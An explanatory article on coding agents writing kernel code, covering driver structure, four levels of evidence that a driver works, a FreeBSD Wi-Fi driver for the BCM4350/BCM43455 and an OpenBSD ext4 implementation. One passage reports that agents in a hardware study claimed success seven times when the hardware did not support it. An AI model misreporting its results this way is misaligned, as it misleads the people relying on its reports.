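# AI-written device drivers and other systems code: what works, what is missing and how to tell

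## What a device driver does and when it is finished

A device driver is the software an operating system uses to control one kind of hardware, such as a network card, a printer or a camera. A network driver can pass a demonstration by joining a network and loading a web page. To be reliable, it must still do both after the laptop has slept overnight, after someone has removed and reinserted the card, and after next month's system update.

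Most drivers run inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine. In *Understanding Modern Device Drivers* (2012), Kadav and Swift counted about 5 million lines of driver code in Linux, 70% of the kernel. Programmers now hand some of this work to coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands, read the results and repeat, with little or no human typing. The public usually sees only a demo, such as an agent-written Wi-Fi driver for FreeBSD joining a network. A demo is a run chosen by the maker in which the program does its main task once under normal conditions.

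### One packet through a driver

Before a Linux computer can receive packets through a network card on PCI, the standard connection for expansion cards, the kernel has to match the card with its driver. Every card carries a vendor number and a device number, and every driver registers a table of the numbers it supports. When the kernel finds a card with a matching entry, it calls the driver's probe function, which returns zero if the driver accepts the card or an error code if it doesn't.

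The driver then sets up the card. Mares and Grundler's *How To Write Linux PCI Drivers* gives the usual order: enable the card, reserve the address ranges the processor uses to reach it, declare how much memory the card can address, allocate the data structures that the card and driver share, install an interrupt handler, initialise the chip, and switch on its data transfer. Even the first call can fail, so the driver has to check its return value.

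The reserved address ranges lead to the card's registers, small storage cells that the processor reads and writes as if they were memory. The driver might write to one register to reset the card and read another to get the card's status. Many cards also contain a small processor that needs a program, the firmware, before the card can do anything useful. The driver requests the firmware as a file and copies it onto the card. It can request calibration data the same way, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* to its firmware interface.

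Packets are too bulky to pass through registers one value at a time, so the card reads and writes main memory directly while the processor does something else. This is called direct memory access, or DMA. It is awkward because the driver and the card use different addresses for the same buffer. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, distinguishes three kinds of address. The driver's code refers to a buffer by a virtual address, X. The processor's memory hardware translates X to a physical address, Y. The card uses a bus address, Z, and on many machines a separate translation unit turns Z into Y. The driver therefore passes X to a mapping function, checks for an error, and gives the card the Z that the function returns.

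A network card's driver writes each buffer's address into a descriptor, a short record that also holds a mark showing the record is valid. The card works through a ring of these descriptors. The address must reach memory before the mark does, or the card may act on a stale address. Processors can reorder writes, so the driver puts a barrier (a single instruction or function call) between the two writes.

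When the packet arrives, the card takes the next descriptor, copies the packet into the buffer at Z and raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing and run the driver's handler. In the textbook version, from O'Reilly's *Network Drivers* (2005), the handler reads a status register to tell a new packet from a finished transmission. The driver then wraps the data in the kernel's standard packet container, fills in the interface and the protocol, updates its counters and passes the container up to the network layer. Linux now does less inside the interrupt. According to the kernel documentation's *NAPI* page, the handler masks further interrupts and schedules a poll function, which soon afterwards processes a batch of packets up to a set budget. Once the batch is done and no packets are waiting, the driver re-enables interrupts.

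All of this is the main path, the steps that run when nothing goes wrong, and it is a small part of a real driver. In the 2000s, only about a tenth of the code in e1000, Linux's driver for a family of Intel gigabit Ethernet cards, dealt directly with sending and receiving packets. Most of the rest set the card up, cleaned up after it, managed it or handled errors.

### What the main path leaves out

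A compiler rarely reports that part of a driver is missing. The structure that describes a Linux PCI driver has fields for suspend, resume, shutdown and error-handling functions, and a driver can leave these empty and still load. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Error Recovery* page, the kernel treats any missing error callback as unsupported.

A stub, which is a function that returns without doing the work its name describes, is harder to notice than an empty slot. Some stubs are legitimate. When someone builds Linux without PCI support, most of the PCI functions become stubs that do nothing or return an error code, so that other code still compiles. But if a stub in an error handler returns "recovered" for a card that has not recovered, the kernel carries on as if the card were fine.

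Eight things tend to lie off the main path. The first is error recovery. On some IBM machines, a hardware error on the PCI bus makes the system isolate the card, after which every read returns all ones and writes have no effect. A driver that loops until some register changes will then loop forever. The system eventually logs an infinite loop, and the card needs a reboot. Kadav, Renzelmann and Swift, in *Tolerating Hardware Device Failures in Software*, found many existing drivers that crash or hang when their device fails.

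A driver needs locks because two processors can run it at the same moment. A lock makes the second processor wait until the first has finished with the data they share. Locking can still fail if the driver makes calls in the wrong order. According to the Linux kernel documentation, calling the function that disables a NAPI instance several times in a row deadlocks, which means the caller waits for something that will never happen. A less obvious problem is that this function waits only until the poll function gives up ownership of the instance, not until it returns. If the poll function touches its data after giving up ownership, another processor may already have freed the memory.

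Teardown, the work of shutting a driver down, mostly depends on doing things in the right order. The driver has to stop DMA before it frees the buffers, or the card will keep writing into memory that something else now uses. Mares and Grundler list corruption, hangs and hard crashes as results, and add that several "mature" drivers used to get this wrong. They also describe what can happen when two devices share an interrupt line. If one driver unloads without stopping its card from raising interrupts, no remaining driver handles them, and the system hangs for 100,000 iterations before it masks the line. The other device then stops working properly too. The same removal code runs when a user pulls a card out of a live slot, but by then the driver can no longer reach the card to turn its interrupts off.

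After suspend and resume, the card may have lost its settings while programs still hold open connections through it. Wysocki, in *Device Power Management Basics*, writes that handling hardware that has gone through a reset may be "the hardest part, and the one most protected by NDA'd documents" (an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement). A driver that assumes the old state can send commands to a card with no running firmware, and the user wakes the laptop to find no network. Some devices keep their firmware through a reboot, so the driver can skip loading it, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver's author must still make sure the firmware file is available on resume.

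One driver usually serves a whole family of chips, and the variants differ in ways that a developer with one card cannot discover. For example, a soft reset is enough for most PCI devices to recover from a bus error, but certain QLogic storage adapters need a deeper one, and Linux's QLogic driver sets a flag for those models only. Without the flag, recovery can fail on a customer's adapter even if it works on the developer's.

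A driver must also handle hostile input, which for a Wi-Fi driver can be anything that someone within radio range transmits. The packets a driver sends can be unsafe too. Ethernet has a minimum packet length, 60 bytes in O'Reilly's example. If the driver is given a shorter packet and transmits 60 bytes from where it starts, the extra bytes are whatever was next in memory. O'Reilly reports that many drivers, for Linux and other systems, leaked data this way. Loading a web page would not reveal the leak, but an attacker could collect the data by sending short requests and reading the padding in the replies.

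They might also miss low speed. The textbook driver interrupts the processor for every packet received. This is often acceptable, but a fast card can receive thousands of packets a second, and handling that many interrupts slows the whole system. The polling scheme above is meant to reduce this load, though O'Reilly describes it as harder to write for.

The last item is upkeep, which never ends. Linux developers promise to keep the kernel's interface to application programs stable, but they make no such promise for the interfaces that drivers use. They change function names, structures and parameters inside the kernel whenever they find a better way. Kroah-Hartman counts at least three reworks of the USB interfaces alone in *The Linux Kernel Driver Interface*. Whoever changes an interface also repairs the drivers in the main Linux source that use it. But a driver kept in its developer's own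 repository, where most agent-written drivers start, may stop compiling after a kernel update.

### Why kernel code is harder to check

When an ordinary application crashes, the kernel keeps running and the developer can look at what happened. A kernel crash can stop the whole system and destroy much of the evidence, as O'Reilly's *Debugging Techniques* (2005) warns. The last lines of the log may never reach the disk, because the software that would have written them has stopped.

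Many of these errors also depend on timing and are hard to reproduce. In the earlier example of two writes to a descriptor, a driver without the barrier may run for years without failing on a processor that keeps its writes in order. On a different processor, the same source code may, on rare occasions, give the card a stale address, and a test would catch the error only if it were running on that machine when it happened. Checkers for memory errors and lock order help, but only if the faulty code runs during the test.

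Kadav and colleagues point out that regular stress testing has trouble finding the bugs they studied, because the device triggers them regardless of the software load. A tester has to simulate the fault. O'Reilly's teaching driver, snull, has an option that simulates a stuck transmitter once every *n* packets to exercise the recovery code.

The remaining difficulty is knowing what the right behaviour is. Vendors often don't publish hardware manuals, and a chip can behave differently from what its manual describes, in which case the vendor may list the differences as errata. The kernel's guides also go out of date. Mares and Grundler warn readers about "bit rot" in their guide and refer them to the source code when something does not work as described.

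For this reason, a reference implementation, meaning existing working code for the same job, is very useful. An agent can read or port it, and a tester can compare the agent's version with it. A Linux driver for the same chip contains details that no public manual gives, though often without the reasons for them. For example, a strange delay between two register writes may be a hard-won workaround, and a port that removes it will probably still pass the demo but could fail later.

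### The agent's feedback loop

Agents get a lot wrong on the first attempt and recover by trying again. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop, with tools to read and write files, run commands and run tests, that iterates until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. The feedback from each attempt limits how well the loop works. A compiler error with a line number is far more useful than "it froze".

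*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) implements the full development loop for embedded software, meaning programs that run inside devices. The agent starts from a plain-text description of what a device should do. It writes the code and its own tests, builds and runs them, reads the failures, makes repairs, and decides when to submit. A hidden evaluator grades the result only after the agent submits it. The evaluator is an oracle, a trusted source of right answers used to check the output automatically. In the main version of the experiment, the agent gets no detailed feedback from the oracle, so it has to judge its work from what it can observe.

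The code in that benchmark runs on simulated devices in QEMU, an emulator, which is software that imitates a computer or a device so that code can run without the real hardware. Emulators suit agents very well because an agent can recover from a crash with one restart command, read the log from a file outside the crashed machine, and repeat the same run a thousand times. But García-Carrasco and colleagues do not present simulation as a substitute for validation on real devices. They represent sensors and motors as messages on a simulated serial line and deliberately leave out the electrical side. An emulated network card has a similar limit, since it behaves as the emulator's programmers understood the real card and may have none of its errata.

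Real hardware tends to interrupt the loop when the outcome is not text. If the agent runs on the machine whose kernel it has crashed, it stops too, and a person has to press the power button. If the code drives a display, somebody may have to look at the screen and type in a description. A round that took seconds then takes minutes, and the agent gets only the details the person noticed.

Code for radio hardware can fail without any visible error. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a small tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal. If a timer in the tag's code is off by half a percent, the code still compiles and runs without error, but the receiver rejects the packets, and no single device detects the problem. Normally an engineer finds the fault with a spectrum analyser and tells the agent what to fix.

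In October 2026 they reported a test in which the agent could use the instruments itself. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each did four tasks twice, once in the vendor's ordinary coding agent with the hardware attached and once through a harness with measuring tools, automatic checks and expert notes. The harness raised completion from 54% of runs to 79%. On the hardest task, in which a commercial receiver had to accept the tag's packets, completion rose from one run in six to five in six. The sample is small and the harness combines several kinds of help, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the measurements. Still, the gain was largest on the task that involved the most devices, where one would expect an agent without instruments to struggle most.

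In the runs without the harness, agents reported success seven times when the hardware's behaviour did not support it. All seven reports came from the two smallest-tier models. The larger models made no unsupported claims in these runs, though they also failed some tasks. Because an agent's own report can be wrong, Shah and colleagues graded every run with an independent check.

### Four levels of claim

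People say that a driver "works" on the strength of very different evidence. Four levels cover most of what they mean:

1. It compiles. The compiler accepted the code and produced a file that the system can, in principle, load. This rules out misspelt names and wrong types. The mistimed radio tag reached this level, and so does a driver made entirely of stubs.
2. It runs its main path. Someone loaded the driver on a stated device or emulator, and it did its main task at least once. A demo is evidence at this level, however impressive the task.
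3. It passes tests its author did not write. The author here includes the agent and the person who directed it. An existing test suite counts, as does a hidden evaluator or a comparison with a reference implementation. Tests that the agent wrote for itself do not, because an agent that misread the manual will build the same misreading into both.
4. It survives ordinary use. People use the driver for their own work over weeks, through sleep, unplugging and updates, preferably on machines that the author did not pick, and somebody keeps a record of what breaks.

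The levels describe the strength of the evidence that a driver works, so the code may be better than its level suggests. A driver known only from a demo might handle suspend perfectly, even though nobody has shown that yet. Drivers do not always reach the levels in order, since a maker may use a driver daily for months without running an outside test on it.

The third level depends heavily on the quality of the tests. The software decoder in Shah and colleagues' automatic checks tolerated more timing error than the commercial receiver did, so a tag could pass the checks and still fail with the product. They therefore graded acceptance by the receiver separately. Similarly, if a test suite for a network driver never suspends the machine, passing it doesn't show whether the driver handles resume.

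Functional completeness is a separate measure of how much of the specification, or of a mature equivalent's functionality, is implemented and shown to work. A Wi-Fi driver that supports one chip and one kind of network could keep working through a year of ordinary use by its owner and still lack most features of the Linux driver for the same chip family. Whether that matters depends on who else wants to use the driver.

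## A Wi-Fi driver for FreeBSD

At the start of 2026, Vladimir Varankin wanted to run FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, on an unused 2016 MacBook Pro. FreeBSD had no working driver for the laptop's Wi-Fi chip, Broadcom's BCM4350. The usual workaround is wifibox, which runs the card from a small Linux virtual machine and connects FreeBSD to the network through it. Varankin wanted a driver in FreeBSD's own kernel, so he had coding agents write one. By late February, the driver could join a home network.

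### A failed port, then a specification

Linux already had a driver for this family of chips, brcmfmac. Varankin first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to adapt it using LinuxKPI, a compatibility layer that gives Linux drivers FreeBSD versions of the kernel functions they call. The attempt failed quickly. According to sk's *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD*, the agent struggled with missing features, and the code kept crashing the kernel.

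An expert might not have got much further by this route. FreeBSD's *LinuxKPI 802.11 and Native Wireless Update*, from early 2026, describes the project's own port of brcmfmac. The port compiled and loaded the chip's firmware, but it could not create a network interface because LinuxKPI still lacked some of the Linux functions for configuring Wi-Fi and network devices. Bjoern Zeeb, the developer working on the port, did not know how big the gap was, and wrote in *porting bwfm from N/OBSD* (2026) that it "could boil down to three functions" or to a lot more. An agent that takes this route probably has to extend LinuxKPI as well as port the driver.

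Varankin dropped the code and opened a new session in Pi, another coding agent (unrelated to the Raspberry Pi discussed later). This time he asked for a detailed description of how the Linux driver works, and Pi produced an 11-chapter specification. He had other models, including Codex and Opus, check it against the Linux source. He then started a new project, in which an agent wrote a native FreeBSD driver from the specification, without LinuxKPI. No version numbers are given for these models, so the date is the best guide to what they could do.

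The agent also had a good feedback loop. It could log in to a virtual machine, build and load the driver there, and read the result. If the driver crashed the kernel, the virtual machine rebooted in seconds and the main computer kept running. Varankin made the agent write its main decisions into files so that a later session could continue the work of an earlier one.

In the thread about the project on Hacker News, a technology forum, a commenter who seems to be Varankin expressed surprise at how often the agent debugged kernel crashes that its own code had caused, using stack traces and crash dumps. Another reader answered that this works for simple faults, but that if badly synchronised DMA corrupts memory, the kernel may crash a million clock cycles later in unrelated code, and the dump then contains nothing about the cause. However, one person said an agent had found a race condition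 that hung a program (not necessarily a driver) about once in 200 runs, though the complete fix took a dozen rounds over a couple of days.

### Why the specification may have helped

A Linux driver mixes facts about the chip, such as which message makes it join a network, with the way Linux organises its drivers. A port through LinuxKPI has to keep both. A specification can include only the facts about the chip, leaving the implementer free to follow FreeBSD's conventions.

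Mistakes are also easier to fix in a document. If the chapter on loading firmware gives a wrong memory offset, a proofreader can find the error by checking the chapter against the Linux source, but in a finished driver the same error might look like a dead card. The document also leaves the model more room to work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and 11 orderly chapters take up less of a fresh session than the Linux source and code from a failed port would.

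It is unclear how much the specification contributed to the success, because Varankin changed several things at once. He also abandoned LinuxKPI, which may have been the main obstacle, and organised the work far more carefully. A fair comparison would give a fresh agent the same test machine and the Linux source but no specification. Varankin reports no such run in his messages to FreeBSD's mailing list.

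The specification was also full of C code from the Linux driver, as one reader pointed out in the copy of the thread on the mirror site frontpage. That bothered people who were arguing about licences, but it probably made the new driver more accurate, since exact values and data layouts are easy to lose in a prose description. The models proofread the specification against the Linux source, so they could catch misreadings of that source but not quirks of the chip that the Linux programmers had never written down.

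### A chip that does much of the work itself

To join a Wi-Fi network, a device has to scan the channels, authenticate with the access point, register with it and agree on encryption keys. For every packet after that, it has to choose a transmission rate, encrypt the data, wait for an acknowledgement and resend if none arrives. On a SoftMAC chip, the operating system does much of this management and the driver has to take part in it. On a FullMAC chip, firmware on the card does most of it. The kernel page *Broadcom brcmsmac(PCIe) and brcmfmac(SDIO/USB) drivers* lists brcmfmac as a FullMAC driver and the related brcmsmac as a SoftMAC one.

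A driver for the BCM4350 therefore has less to do. It loads the firmware, sends it commands such as "scan" or "join this network", handles the events that come back, and moves packets in and out. Broadcom's engineers had already written the code with the tightest timing, so the agent didn't have to. The same workflow might have gone much worse on a SoftMAC chip, but nobody in this case tried one.

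FreeBSD's Wi-Fi layer, net80211, is designed to manage much of the connection itself, but on a FullMAC chip the firmware handles whole stages and reports the outcome. The driver has to translate between the two, and that translation also determines what FreeBSD's status commands display. The firmware can also hang, and a good driver would detect this, reload the firmware and restore the connection.

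### What worked on the MacBook

The finished driver could scan for networks and connect on both the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz bands with WPA2, the password-based security that most home networks use. sk adds that it had some stability issues and was mostly for testing. Readers of the thread quoted Varankin's own post, in which he said that he had written none of the code, that there were "several known issues", and that nobody should use the driver for anything beyond study.

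Varankin announced the project to FreeBSD's developers on 10 March. *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI* (Varankin, 2026) points to a repository that documents the testing approach, the decisions made and the known issues, which he and the agents were still working through in his spare time. Neither the announcement nor sk's article mentions sleep, transfer speed or recovery from a firmware crash. Sleep is probably the most pressing of these for a laptop owner.

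On the scale from the previous section, this driver runs its main path on one stated machine. Nobody has reported that other people have tested it or used it normally for weeks.

One Hacker News reader who went through some of the C code estimated that the driver checked for null pointers in perhaps 3% of the places where it should. The reader also found uninitialized variables, unexplained numbers throughout, and error handling that changed style within a single function. Another reader traced the pointer in the first reader's example to where FreeBSD sets it up, when the driver attaches to the card, and argued that checking it again in every function would be unusual in low-level C. That seems a fair answer about the pointer, but it doesn't address the complaint about error handling, and neither reader mentioned running the driver.

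### The port to the Raspberry Pi 4

On 11 March, Beastie (2026), a member of the mailing list, asked how long it would take to do the same for the Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer with a related Broadcom chip, the BCM43455. One complication, Beastie noted, is that this chip connects through SDIO instead of PCI.

SDIO grew out of the slot for SD memory cards. A PCI card can fetch packets from main memory by itself, using the ring of descriptors described earlier. Over SDIO, the computer sends the card commands and blocks of data through a separate controller. The commands to the firmware can stay much the same, but the code that sends them has to change. The kernel also finds the chip differently. On a board like this, it reads about part of the hardware from a device tree, a data file that describes what is connected where.

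Varankin replied the next day that it would be fun to try. The work took a little over two weeks and, by his account, did not go smoothly. On 28 March 2026 he reported that the board had joined his home Wi-Fi and sent traffic to the internet. He had to patch the FreeBSD 15.0 kernel and correct a device tree overlay, a small file that amends the main device tree. Anyone who wants to repeat the result therefore also has to replace the kernel, which is a much bigger change than loading one extra module. He called the code "a mess" and kept a list of things to fix before he would ask the agents for a thorough review.

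By then the project no longer used Zig, a newer systems language that had been part of the original design. About 4.7% of the MacBook driver was in Zig, and nearly all the rest was in C. The recorded decision was to use C wherever the driver dealt with the kernel and Zig only for pure logic. sk writes that the agents chose this independently, but by Varankin's account, he was more comfortable with Zig and expected it to help him understand code he had not written. Zig did not fit easily with the kernel's linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into a working module, and the extra layers it needed took more of his attention than he had hoped. The trouble got worse on the Raspberry Pi's ARM processor, so he dropped it.

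The person directing the agents could not easily judge their C, so it was sensible to try moving part of the code into a language with a compiler he trusted more. But only a twentieth of the driver ever moved, and the parts that interacted with the hardware and the kernel, where a mistake could do the most damage, stayed in C.

### Reading the network output

Varankin's message of 28 March includes the output of the commands he ran, so anyone can check what the demo amounts to.

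The kernel's version line gives its build time as 22:59 Central European Time (21:59 UTC) on 27 March. He sent the message less than two and a half hours later, at 00:25 UTC, so the tests cover at most that long on this kernel. The list of loaded modules includes the new driver. The firmware folder holds three files for the chip: the firmware itself, a table of regional radio limits, and settings for this particular board.

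The next command, `ifconfig`, shows the state of the wireless interface, which is running and "associated", meaning that an access point has accepted it. The network is on channel 116, in the 5 GHz band. The security mode is WPA2, with AES encryption keys in place, and the interface has an address on the home network. This is good evidence that the driver loaded the firmware, sent it the right commands and completed the WPA2 key exchange.

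Other fields in the output, `-ht`, `-ampdu` and `-amsdu`, suggest that something is missing, because a minus sign means that a feature is off. `ht` stands for "high throughput", the main feature set of 802.11n, a Wi-Fi standard from 2009. The other two are ways of bundling several packets into one transmission, which give 802.11n much of its speed. If the output is accurate, the board had fallen back to Wi-Fi from before 2009.

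But the same output describes the channel as a high-throughput channel and the connection mode as `11na`, which is 802.11n on 5 GHz. This contradicts the minus signs. Since the firmware on a FullMAC chip negotiates these features with the access point, the radio may have been using 802.11n while the driver failed to report it to FreeBSD. The driver most likely never filled in two other fields. The transmit power is 0, and the country code is 511, a FreeBSD debugging value that belongs to no country. A large file transfer could help show whether 802.11n was on. The top rate without it is 54 megabits a second, so a faster transfer would prove the minus signs wrong, though a slower one would be inconclusive.

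The last command was `traceroute`, which finds the machines between a computer and a destination. It sends three small packets to each in turn and times the replies. Varankin traced the route to 1.1.1.1, a public server.

| Hop | Where | Reply times (ms, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home network, address ending in .114 | 186, 34, 54 |
| 2 | Home network, address ending in .1 | 50, 48, 49 |
| 3 | Beyond the home | 56, 45, 57 |
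| 4 | Beyond the home | 47, 13, 48 |
| 5 | Beyond the home | 52, 52, 50 |
| 6 | Beyond the home | 54, 43, 59 |
| 7 | Beyond the home | 49, 49, 46 |
| 8 | 1.1.1.1 | 51, 50, 57 |

All 24 packets got a reply, so the board could exchange data with the wider internet. But on FreeBSD, the option Varankin used to select the wireless interface sets only the sender's address, and the routing table still determines which interface the packets leave through. If a network cable was also plugged in, they could have gone out through it. The slow replies make this unlikely, because a wired hop inside a home normally takes less than a millisecond.

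A first hop over home Wi-Fi usually takes a few milliseconds, but in the table it took between 34 and 186. The times barely change with distance. Of the 24 replies, 21 took between 43 and 59 milliseconds, whether they came from the next room or from the far end of the route. One reply from the fourth hop arrived after 13 milliseconds, so packets could get that far and back quickly. Most of the delay must therefore arise close to the board.

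The output does not show where the delay occurs. A driver that checked for incoming packets only on a timer, about every 50 milliseconds, would produce very similar output. Power saving on the card could also hold packets back. The first reply came from one local address and the second from another, so an extra device on the home network was forwarding the traffic and may have slowed it down. Running the same trace from a laptop on the same Wi-Fi would help show whether the delay comes from the board or the network.

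The trace shows very little about speed or stability. The 24 packets, at 40 bytes each, total less than a kilobyte, and the exchange could have taken only a few seconds. A fault can take much longer to appear, as repair notes in the luxferre code repository show. The notes concern bwn, another FreeBSD driver for Broadcom cards, and don't present it as an AI project. After one repair, bwn could shut down cleanly, but about 47 minutes into a session the machine still crashed in the kernel's general networking code while handling a packet from a different Wi-Fi card. The notes attribute the crash to memory corruption, and the fix changes how bwn clears its receive ring when it stops.

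### The objections on the list and elsewhere

Many people asked why Varankin had not started from OpenBSD, a close relative of FreeBSD that has had its own driver for these chips, bwfm, for years. NetBSD, another relative, has one too. Porting from such a similar system looks easier than starting from Linux, and Nuno Teixeira asked on the mailing list whether FreeBSD could simply import bwfm.

Zeeb answered that at least three or four people had started porting bwfm over the years and that "everyone went silent". That was why FreeBSD had turned to the Linux driver. His answer weakens the claim that the OpenBSD route was easy, though it doesn't explain why those people stopped. They may have hit a hard technical problem or run out of time, and some may have got a laptop online before they gave up. Varankin published his driver at a stage when many hobbyists would still keep theirs private,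 so comparing it with the earlier attempts may make the agents look slightly better than they are.

Adrian Chadd (2026) gave a technical reason to start from the Linux drivers: they support more features than the OpenBSD ones, such as letting the computer act as an access point for other devices. Varankin had not demonstrated any of these extra features, so there was no evidence yet that his driver had benefited from the choice. Chadd called the work "pretty neat" and encouraged him to clean it up and get it running on more machines. He also suggested comparing the new driver with the Linux original line by line to see which changes could become mechanical conversion rules. If that worked, the rules could be more useful to FreeBSD than this driver, since they might apply to other Linux drivers that people want to port.

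Hacker News readers estimated that the MacBook project took about two months. One of them, going by experience with storage drivers, guessed that a newcomer to kernel code could get something reasonably stable working in two weeks, though that guess is about a different kind of hardware. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much work the agents saved. Varankin doesn't say how many hours he spent, and two months of occasional evenings could be less human work than two weeks of full-time programming.

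He said in his announcement that he was not proposing the code for inclusion in FreeBSD, and that he did not think AI could yet produce something reliable in one go. He did think the tools could be "a huge multiplier" for building, testing, explaining and reviewing complex code. His results support this claim at least for building.

FreeBSD's own effort aimed to produce shared code that many drivers can use. In March, Zeeb had a separate SDIO implementation that he considered 85% finished, tested mostly on Realtek hardware. He wanted to complete his work on other Wi-Fi chips before returning to Broadcom. Varankin's agents got one laptop and one small board online sooner, but only Varankin was maintaining the code.

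As of early December 2026, the message of 28 March appears to be the latest public news of Varankin's driver. The agents may have fixed some of its faults since then, and newer models might do the whole job better, but nobody seems to have published another attempt. FreeBSD's status page *Wireless Work In Progress, station mode for modern drivers*, whose last news entry is from 31 March, lists the official brcmfmac port as able to compile and to load firmware, but still not part of the normal build. For someone with the same MacBook, wifibox remains the safer choice. One Hacker News reader suggested the even simpler fix of replacing the Broadcom card with one that FreeBSD already supports.

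## An ext4 file system for OpenBSD

Between September 2025 and March 2026, Thomas de Grivel used ChatGPT and Claude Code to write kernel code that lets OpenBSD use ext4 disks. The code is a file system, which decides which blocks of data belong to which file, while a disk's device driver moves those blocks to and from the disk. Both usually run in the kernel, but a fault in a file system can do more lasting damage than a fault in a driver, such as a Wi-Fi failure that the user clears by rebooting. A file system that writes to the wrong block can ruin a file that nobody opens for a year, and by then the backups may contain the ruined copy too.

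ext4 is the most common file system on Linux. OpenBSD has its own, FFS2, plus older code for ext2, ext4's ancestor, which can read some ext4 disks but rejects those that use certain newer features. De Grivel explained why he wanted more in *Started working on OpenBSD ext4fs implementation* (2025). On disks larger than 2 terabytes, he had to wait hours for OpenBSD's disk checker, fsck, which usually found almost nothing wrong. ext4 keeps a journal, a log of recent changes that makes most of these long checks unnecessary. He was completely new to kernel programming.

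### From first mount to 600 MB/s

One early obstacle was calculating checksums exactly as Linux does, which an ext4 implementation has to do. ext4 stores these checksums with its metadata (the records that describe files and free space). According to de Grivel, Linux leaves out the last step of the standard calculation, and the ext4 documentation is wrong about this. He and ChatGPT took days to work it out. They could tell when their results were wrong by comparing them with the checksums on a disk formatted by Linux.

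By 1 September 2025, OpenBSD could mount an ext4 partition (attach it to the directory tree) and report its size and free space. On 27 October, de Grivel wrote in *OpenBSD ext4fs update* (2025) that the code could also read the disk's top directory's inode, which holds details such as the directory's size and owner. But the kernel was now panicking (stopping after a fatal error), and he asked readers for help because he didn't know what to do.

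The next entry in that log is from 11 March 2026, when the code could both read and write. It is unclear what got him past the panics. Coding agents improved over those months, but he names no model versions, and he may simply have spent more time on it. He then reported speeds three times in a week:

| Date (2026) | Disk | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | USB 3 stick | 200 MB/s read-only, almost 500 KB/s read/write |
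| 13 March | NVMe solid-state drive | 64 MB/s reading, 256 MB/s writing "from cache" |
| 16–18 March | NVMe solid-state drive | 600 MB/s reading and writing |

The first read/write figure is about 400 times lower than the read-only one. It equals one 4 KB block every 8 milliseconds. That would be consistent with code that waits for the stick to finish each block before sending the next, but de Grivel doesn't give a cause.

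On 13 March he announced "full read/write support". Reads were slower than from the USB stick, even though the new disk was a much faster kind. Clustered reads, which fetch a run of neighbouring blocks in one request, raised the read speed to 600 MB/s. The write speed is a poor measure of the disk's performance, since a write to cache only has to reach memory, and the kernel can copy it to the disk later.

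De Grivel measured FFS2 at 830 MB/s on the same NVMe disk and reported a 38% difference. This means FFS2 was 38% faster than his code, which makes his code about 28% slower than FFS2. He doesn't give the file size or say whether the cache affected these results. If the numbers are roughly right, though, speed was no longer a serious problem.

De Grivel reviewed the code, built the kernels, rebooted and tested, while the agents did most of the writing and searched OpenBSD's source for him. When they asked to read Linux source files, he refused. He wrote that most of the new code derived from OpenBSD's own ext2 code, which could already write to disks at a decent speed. The ext2 code was a good reference for most of the job, but ext2 has no journal, so the agents had no journaling code there to adapt. De Grivel had also ruled out using Linux's ext4 journaling code.

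### A power cut during a file append

De Grivel posted the code to OpenBSD's technical mailing list on 17 March. Corbet (2026), in *Vibe-coded ext4 for OpenBSD*, reports that the code provided full read and write access and passed e2fsck, the standard checker for ext4 disks, but did not support journaling, the feature de Grivel had started the project to get.

A small example shows what was missing. A file occupies one block, number 4, and a program appends enough text to need a second, number 5. OSTEP's *Crash Consistency*, a chapter of a free operating systems textbook, lists three things that the file system must then write to the disk:

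- the file's inode, which also holds the numbers of its blocks and must now include block 5
- the bitmap, which has one bit per block to show whether the block is in use
- the new text itself, in block 5

These three are in different places on the disk, so it can't write them all at once. It may also write them out of order, according to the University of Washington's course notes *Crash Consistency*. If the power fails partway, any one or two of the three may have reached the disk.

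| What reached the disk | State after the restart |
|---|---|
| Text only | The structures agree, as if the append had never happened. The new text is lost. |
| Bitmap only | Block 5 counts as used, but no file includes it. |
| Inode only | The file includes block 5, which holds old data, and the bitmap shows the block as free. |
| Inode and bitmap | The structures agree, but the end of the file is junk. |
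| Inode and text | The file looks right, but the bitmap shows block 5 as free. |
| Bitmap and text | Block 5 holds the new text, but no file includes it. |

The case in the fifth row is the most dangerous because the file looks intact at first. The user opens it, finds everything there and carries on working. Later the file system needs a free block, picks number 5 and writes part of another file over the text. The cases in the second and sixth rows only waste space, which Kim (2026), in lecture slides for Seoul National University, calls a space leak.

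A real ext4 disk has more to update, including counts of free blocks and checksums for most of these structures. Renaming a file or deleting a large one can involve many more writes than an append.

The journal makes the related changes take effect together. In ext4's default mode, the append goes like this:

1. The file system writes the new text to block 5.
2. It writes copies of the new inode and bitmap to the journal, a reserved area of the disk. A descriptor block in front of them lists where each copy belongs.
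3. Once the copies are safely on the disk, it adds a commit block, which marks the group, or transaction, as complete.
4. Some time later, it writes the inode and bitmap to their normal places.

The journal keeps the inode and bitmap consistent after a power failure. If the power fails before the commit block is on the disk, the file system ignores the unfinished transaction at the next mount, and the file is as it was before the append. If the power fails after that, the file system copies the inode and bitmap from the journal to their normal places, which is called replay.

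According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Journal (jbd2)*, ext4 normally journals only metadata, so if a program is writing to a file during a crash, the file's contents may still be wrong afterwards. A slower mode journals the contents as well.

A file system without a journal can still be useful. Linux's ext4 code has a no-journal mode, which may suit someone who keeps backups and runs e2fsck after every crash. But e2fsck has to search the whole disk for contradictions, which brings back the long wait that de Grivel wanted to avoid, and it can't always restore what the user lost. In the case shown in the fourth row of the table, for example, e2fsck would find no contradiction to repair.

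### Why a clean e2fsck result is not enough

If nothing interrupts an append, the disk ends up the same whether the code writes the three parts in a safe order or a dangerous one. e2fsck examines only the finished disk, so it gives the same result for both. Running it after a thousand normal sessions wouldn't help, because none of them would leave a half-finished change on the disk.

e2fsck also has no way to know what a file should contain. ext4 keeps no checksums of ordinary file contents, so a file system could store the wrong text in a perfectly valid file and pass.

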